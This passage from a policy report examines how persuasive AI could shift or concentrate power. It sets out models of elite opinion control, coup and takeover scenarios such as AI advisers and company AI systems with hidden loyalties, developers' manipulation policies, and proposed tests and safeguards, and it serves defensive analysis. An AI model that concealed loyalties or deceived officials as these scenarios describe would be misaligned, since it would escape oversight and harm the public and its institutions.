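cost = 25 × (change in support)²

Raising support for the elite's policy from 40% to 50% costs 0.25, which is worth paying. Raising it from 30% to 50% costs 1, so the elite only breaks even. If support starts below 30%, the elite gives up.

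The elite doesn't know which policy it will want next. If 60% of people support the current policy and the elite later wants the other one, it must pay 0.25 to bring support down to 50%. If support is already at 50%, the elite can switch at no cost. A single elite that expects to stay in office therefore never pushes opinion away from an even split, and sometimes pushes toward it. Kunievsky calls an even split polarization, but in this model the term refers only to disagreement, not to mutual dislike. When persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite moves opinion toward the even split faster.

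The result changes if two elites with opposite aims take turns in office. An even split now helps whoever governs next, so the current elite may want to make its policy hard to reverse. Suppose 60% of people support the policy it wants today. Raising support to 70% costs 0.25, and at that level its rival gains nothing by overturning the policy. If the elite has an even chance of wanting the same policy next time, and values a success then at 90% of one now, securing the policy is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.25 it costs.

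If AI cuts the cost of persuasion by three-quarters, the rival can afford to move opinion by 40 percentage points instead of 20. The first elite would then have to raise support to 90% to deter it, which would cost 0.56, more than the 0.45 it is worth. Cheaper persuasion makes the policy easier to win but harder to keep, and since power includes keeping what one has won, neither elite has clearly gained.

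This result depends on the elites taking turns in office whatever the public thinks. A real government could use its influence over opinion to stay in office, which would bring it closer to the single elite in the first version. The two-elite version also assumes that only the elite in office can persuade anyone, so the model is not evidence that AI will favor incumbents.

Its most important assumption for the question of power is that majority opinion becomes policy. The model has no courts, lobbyists or reluctant officials, and nobody has to organize the majority. If winning a majority only raised the chance of getting the policy from 40% to 60%, a majority would be worth 0.2 to the elite, and the elite would find it worthwhile to shift opinion by at most about 9 percentage points instead of 20. An elite that already controlled the officials and courts might not bother with public opinion.

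### What each scenario needs

The last column of this table is a judgment about which step has the least support.

| Scenario | Who gains power | What they already have | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI adviser | An AI system, or whoever controls it | Access to officials, and their trust | Getting enough officials to agree while other advisers object |
| Kastner's company head | The CEO | A leading company, prestige, an unmonitored AI system | Hiding the AI's loyalty from employees and auditors for years |
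| Openly loyal military AI | A head of state | Legal command, a budget, political supporters | Deploying enough obedient systems before courts, legislators or officers stop it |
| Secretly built or hacked forces | A company head, official or officer | A large lead in AI, and factories or existing robots to take over | Keeping the lead and the plan secret |
| Gradual concentration | AI companies and their owners, perhaps with politicians | Capital, computing power, influence over information | Keeping voters and rival elites from reacting for many years |
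| *Polarization by Design* | A governing elite | Office, and more influence over opinion than its rivals | Turning majority opinion into policy |

Persuasion matters most in the first and last rows, where the user relies on other people to act, and least where machines do the work. An AI system acting for itself has the hardest start, because it has none of the listed advantages until someone gives it access. But people are already giving AI systems access to their messages, accounts and work for ordinary reasons, so this obstacle may shrink without any persuasion.

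The scenarios also call for different safeguards. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one company head to gain a decisive lead, but it offers less protection against a head of state, who could require every supplier to provide obedient systems. Audits for hidden loyalties could catch a company that secretly built them into its AI, but they wouldn't help against an army that is openly loyal to a head of state. Davidson and colleagues recommend training military AI to obey the law and dividing control of it so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

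Some safeguards reduce one risk of power concentration but can increase another. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that government oversight might prevent a company from taking over but make it easier for officials to abuse the company's systems. Audits that stop companies from hiding loyalties in their AI would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly preparing to shut its systems down if a government misused them.

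### Whether persuasive AI favors incumbents

Most people who seize power in these scenarios already have a great deal of it. This is weak evidence that persuasive AI favors incumbents, because scenario writers choose characters who could plausibly succeed. The better argument is that persuasion is more useful to someone who has the other things power requires. If AI persuades a skeptical legislator, an industry group can provide a drafted bill and lawyers to defend it, while a tenants' group may have neither.

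The counterargument is that incumbents already had good persuaders, so AI gives small groups something new. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI multiplies what each side has or adds something everyone can use. Suppose a challenger has 10 units of persuasive effort and an incumbent has 100, and each side's share of influence over the public equals its share of the total effort.

| | Challenger | Incumbent | Challenger's share |
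|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| AI doubles each side's effort | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| AI adds 100 units to each side | 110 | 200 | 35% |
| Only the incumbent gets the AI, which doubles its effort | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The incumbent ends up with 200 units in all three cases with AI, but the challenger's position varies widely. An AI system that helps a skilled staff do more would have an effect close to the second row. One that writes, argues and answers voters without a staff would have an effect closer to the third. Ace Parsi's use of chatbots in West Virginia seems to have been of this kind, since few candidates in his position could pay people to answer every text. The fourth row could occur if a company kept its best model for itself, or if an incumbent controlled the channels through which people hear political arguments.

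*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) models how a challenger could gain even more from targeting. The challenger knows what his policy would do and can show voters true but selective evidence about it, while the incumbent does not advertise. Some voters have opposite preferences, so if they all believed the same thing about the policy, at most one side would prefer it to the status quo. The challenger therefore can't win both sides with a single public message, but he can with targeted advertisements that show each side different evidence and so lead them to different beliefs.

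AI could make this strategy cheap for candidates with little money. But in the paper's basic model, the challenger's opponent is passive, which is almost the reverse of the assumption in *Polarization by Design*. A real incumbent could show each group the advertisements the other group received. Small groups would also have to reach voters privately, and only about 1% of people replied to the AI texts that campaigns sent in 2026.

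Incumbents such as a president, an AI company and an old industry may also want different things, and each can use its resources to block the others. Hadshar notes that most powerful people today would lose out if a tiny group gained control. They therefore have a motive and the means to resist, though they may fail to act together in time. Persuasive AI could strengthen incumbents against protest groups and still leave the incumbents as divided as before.

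The incumbent's advantage is probably largest when a decision depends on lasting access to officials, as many regulations do. It should be smallest in a referendum, where voters decide directly and a challenger might need only to get its argument heard. Researchers could test this by giving the same AI tools to randomly chosen small and large groups working on comparable local issues. If the tools help most when combined with organization and resources, the large groups should gain more, especially on issues that officials decide. If a shortage of skilled advocates was holding small groups back, the small groups should gain more, especially in referendums.

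## How developers and regulators assess persuasion, and what their tests leave out

AI developers' tests of their own models mostly measure whether a model can change someone's mind in conversation, which is much narrower than what a trial with real local groups would measure. Developers also disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they must check for before release, and their policies imply different views of what makes it dangerous.

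### How four policies classify persuasion

In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it prepares for severe risks, OpenAI rated models from low to critical on persuasion, as it did on hacking, weapons and autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company would instead handle persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

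OpenAI's announcement did not specify which criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion may fit the last criterion, that the harm be immediate or irreversible, worst, because people's opinions change gradually and tend to drift back. But an election result can be hard to reverse even if the voters who decided it later change their minds. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a forthcoming model had critical hacking abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

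OpenAI has since returned persuasion to its list of risks as "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing beforehand. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These figures are not minimum requirements, but a stolen election could fall well short of both.

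Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches a critical level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory. It recommends weaker protection against theft for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, partly because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

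Some evidence supports that view. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning cut AI's persuasive effect by almost half. But defenses can come too late, as California's law on AI comments did for the air district's vote.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for persuasion. The company leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. One reason it gives for the automated research threshold is that fast progress could disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic therefore treats some shifts in power as potentially catastrophic, but it connects them with technology rather than persuasion.

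By July 2026, Anthropic listed manipulation among the risks covered by its separate framework for complying with regulations, though it had not mentioned manipulation when describing that framework in December 2025.

European rules probably explain part of this change. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks the code emphasizes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and developers who sign must write scenarios of how each risk could occur. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the definition of harmful manipulation, which covers attempts to influence "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Such decision-makers would include a minister who relies on an AI adviser.

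The last column of this table is an interpretation, since none of these policies discusses complements directly.

| Policy | Treatment of persuasion | What makes persuasion dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage rules and monitoring; a named risk without capability levels | Mainly who uses it, and for what |
| Google | An exploratory capability level | The ability itself, where the stakes are high |
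| Anthropic | No threshold in its voluntary policy; covered in its compliance framework | Mainly how people use it |
| EU Code | One of four risks that need particular attention | Scale, or the position of the person persuaded |

### What current tests measure

Google DeepMind (2026) has published the design of its manipulation studies. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model with explicit instructions to steer them, a model with less explicit instructions, or a comparison group without AI. Afterward they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act. They assess how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. The research involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Results differed between public policy, finance and health, so a model that seems safe on one subject may not be safe on another.

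Other developers also test persuasion. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assesses persuasion and manipulation as one of five severe risks.

DeepMind's design tests two of the eight steps from a message to power: the change in belief and the beginning of action. It secures reach and attention by recruiting participants, and it doesn't require them to coordinate with anyone else, keep acting for months, put pressure on an official or defend what they have won. These omissions can make a model look more dangerous than it is if hardly anyone will talk to it, or safer than it is if it will run inside a popular assistant or advise a minister.

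OpenAI's monitoring covers some of what these tests miss, such as how many followers an influence operation has and whether it employs staff. But the monitoring starts only after a model is released and seldom shows whether readers changed their minds, so a regulator would need both kinds of evidence.

The EU Code gives regulators a reason to ask for better tests. Developers who sign it should be able to show that their evaluations are a reasonable guide to a model's behavior in the real world, for example by documenting how test conditions differ from real ones. A single conversation with a paid stranger differs greatly from a year in a political organization. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information, access models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*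 (2026). It could use those powers to ask what a developer's persuasion tests leave out.

### A fuller assessment

A better assessment would test the same model with and without the organization, resources and political opportunity it might have in use. Suppose researchers randomly divide the local chapters of a charity into four groups and count active volunteers after six months. Chapters with no extra help average 20. An AI agent alone raises this to 25, a paid organizer alone to 60, and both together to 140. The agent adds 5 volunteers without an organizer and 80 with one. A developer who tested the agent only without an organizer would conclude that it has little effect.

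The assessment would also have to measure more than opinions.

| Ability | Possible test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people without paying them | Give an openly labeled agent a small advertising budget and no followers | Strangers who choose to talk with it for ten minutes |
| Getting repeated, costly action | Assign supporters of a legal cause to an agent, a human organizer or neither | Meetings attended and monthly gifts over half a year |
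| Recruitment | Follow new members and the people they invite | Further members each one brings in |
| Raising money | Ask strangers to give their own money | Income after costs, including repeat gifts |
| Working through hired people | Have an agent hire people for harmless local jobs | Jobs that pass an inspection, and their full cost |
| Influencing people with authority | Have retired officials run a simulated ministry with an AI adviser | Harmful decisions they approve |

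Recruitment deserves special attention because small differences compound. If each member brings in r others on average, and r is below 1, then 100 initial members eventually become

100 ÷ (1 − r)

The group grows to 200 if r is 0.5 and to 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the group can keep growing until it runs out of willing people. An AI agent that raised r from 0.5 to 0.9 could help a movement more than an agent that changed many more opinions, but an opinion test would not detect the increase in r.

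Tests of whether AI can persuade people to take actions that take effort, such as attending a meeting, need not be impossibly large. If 2% of people attend without AI and 4% do with it, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer in total than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their experiments, though following participants for six months would be harder than recruiting them.

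In the simulated ministry, the adviser would be honest for several weeks, then try to get some randomly chosen teams to approve a harmful budget transfer. Researchers could vary how many officials have to sign, and whether they all consult the same AI system, to learn whether requiring multiple signatures protects against a trusted adviser. Participants would know it was an exercise and wouldn't be risking their careers, so they might be less careful than real officials.

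These tests have drawbacks too. A developer may have replaced a model before a six-month trial of it ends. One solution is to run slow trials on models already in use and check whether quick tests predicted the results. If they did, developers could rely on the quick tests for new models. Researchers also can't ethically run a covert campaign on people who haven't agreed to take part, so they would probably underestimate what a dishonest operator could do. And publishing which recruiting methods worked best would help propagandists.

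### Safeguards matched to bottlenecks

A safeguard is most useful when it preserves a bottleneck that AI is about to remove, or stops one actor from controlling an input everyone else needs.

Chatbots in the EU must now tell users that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For popular assistants, a more relevant rule would require owners to disclose any instruction to favor a candidate or a side of a ballot measure. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel where people who work with AI providers can report violations, which could help employees expose such an instruction.

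Reporting deadlines may be too slow for elections. Under the EU Code, developers must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They have 15 days if the model led to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, a category that probably includes secret political manipulation. A company that discovered such manipulation a week before polling day could report it after the vote and still meet the deadline. But requiring a report within two days might produce hasty accusations that could themselves change the result.

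Broad limits on political use would also hurt legitimate organizers. An incumbent barred from using AI for lobbying still has lobbyists, while a tenants' group may have no other help drafting its case. Restricting hidden sponsorship and false identities therefore seems better than restricting political work in general. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also forbid "demobilization", which usually means discouraging people from taking part in politics. Enforcing any of these rules requires examining private political conversations, which many activists have good reason to fear.

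Identity and payment checks address a different constraint on covert operations, their need for accounts and hired workers. The checks mostly burden honest groups, because there are many more of them. Suppose 10,000 groups use AI agents for political work and 20 of them are covert operations. A check that stops 90% of the covert operations and mistakenly blocks 5% of the others would stop 18 operations and block 499 legitimate groups. Large organizations can appeal with lawyers and paperwork, but a new group might give up. A repressive government could also use a register of who pays for protest software to decide whom to arrest. Checking only accounts that spend a lot or hire many people would reduce these harms, although an operator could split its spending among many accounts.

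Shared access to the strongest models would make it harder for one company or official to gain an exclusive advantage, which Davidson and colleagues identify as a possible route to a coup. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners for defensive work, and then to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. A similar program for persuasion could include rival parties, newsrooms and election authorities, who could learn what arguments the model produces and prepare replies. But it would also give more groups access to a powerful persuasive model, and the developer would choose which groups got it.

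Governments could protect themselves from a dishonest AI adviser by buying systems from several suppliers and having an independent body inspect each one. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. The real chance would be higher if the suppliers used the same underlying model or had the same owner. A small country might not be able to afford to buy and maintain two systems. The inspectors would also need protection from the head of government, who may have the most to gain from a loyal system.

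The final bottleneck is the need for human cooperation, and some safeguards would deliberately preserve it. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in law enforcement, national security and essential government services without human review. But review may mean little if an official has to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each. To be a real check, the official needs time, independent information and protection from being fired for refusing.

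The same is true inside AI companies. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who might misuse a manipulative model, but those measures would do little to stop a chief executive like the one in Kastner's scenario. Anthropic recommends that companies have controls that bind even the chief executive once AI can automate research. However, it does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behavior by insiders. That could expose a secret loyalty, but whoever controls the monitoring system could hide their own activity. People who don't answer to that person therefore need to be able to inspect the system.

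Keeping people in these posts costs money and slows decisions, and a government that fears a faster rival may not accept the delay. Officials can also use their right to refuse against an elected government whose policies they dislike. Legislatures could limit that problem by protecting only refusals of unlawful orders, and by concentrating on posts that control force, elections and the instructions given to widely used AI systems.
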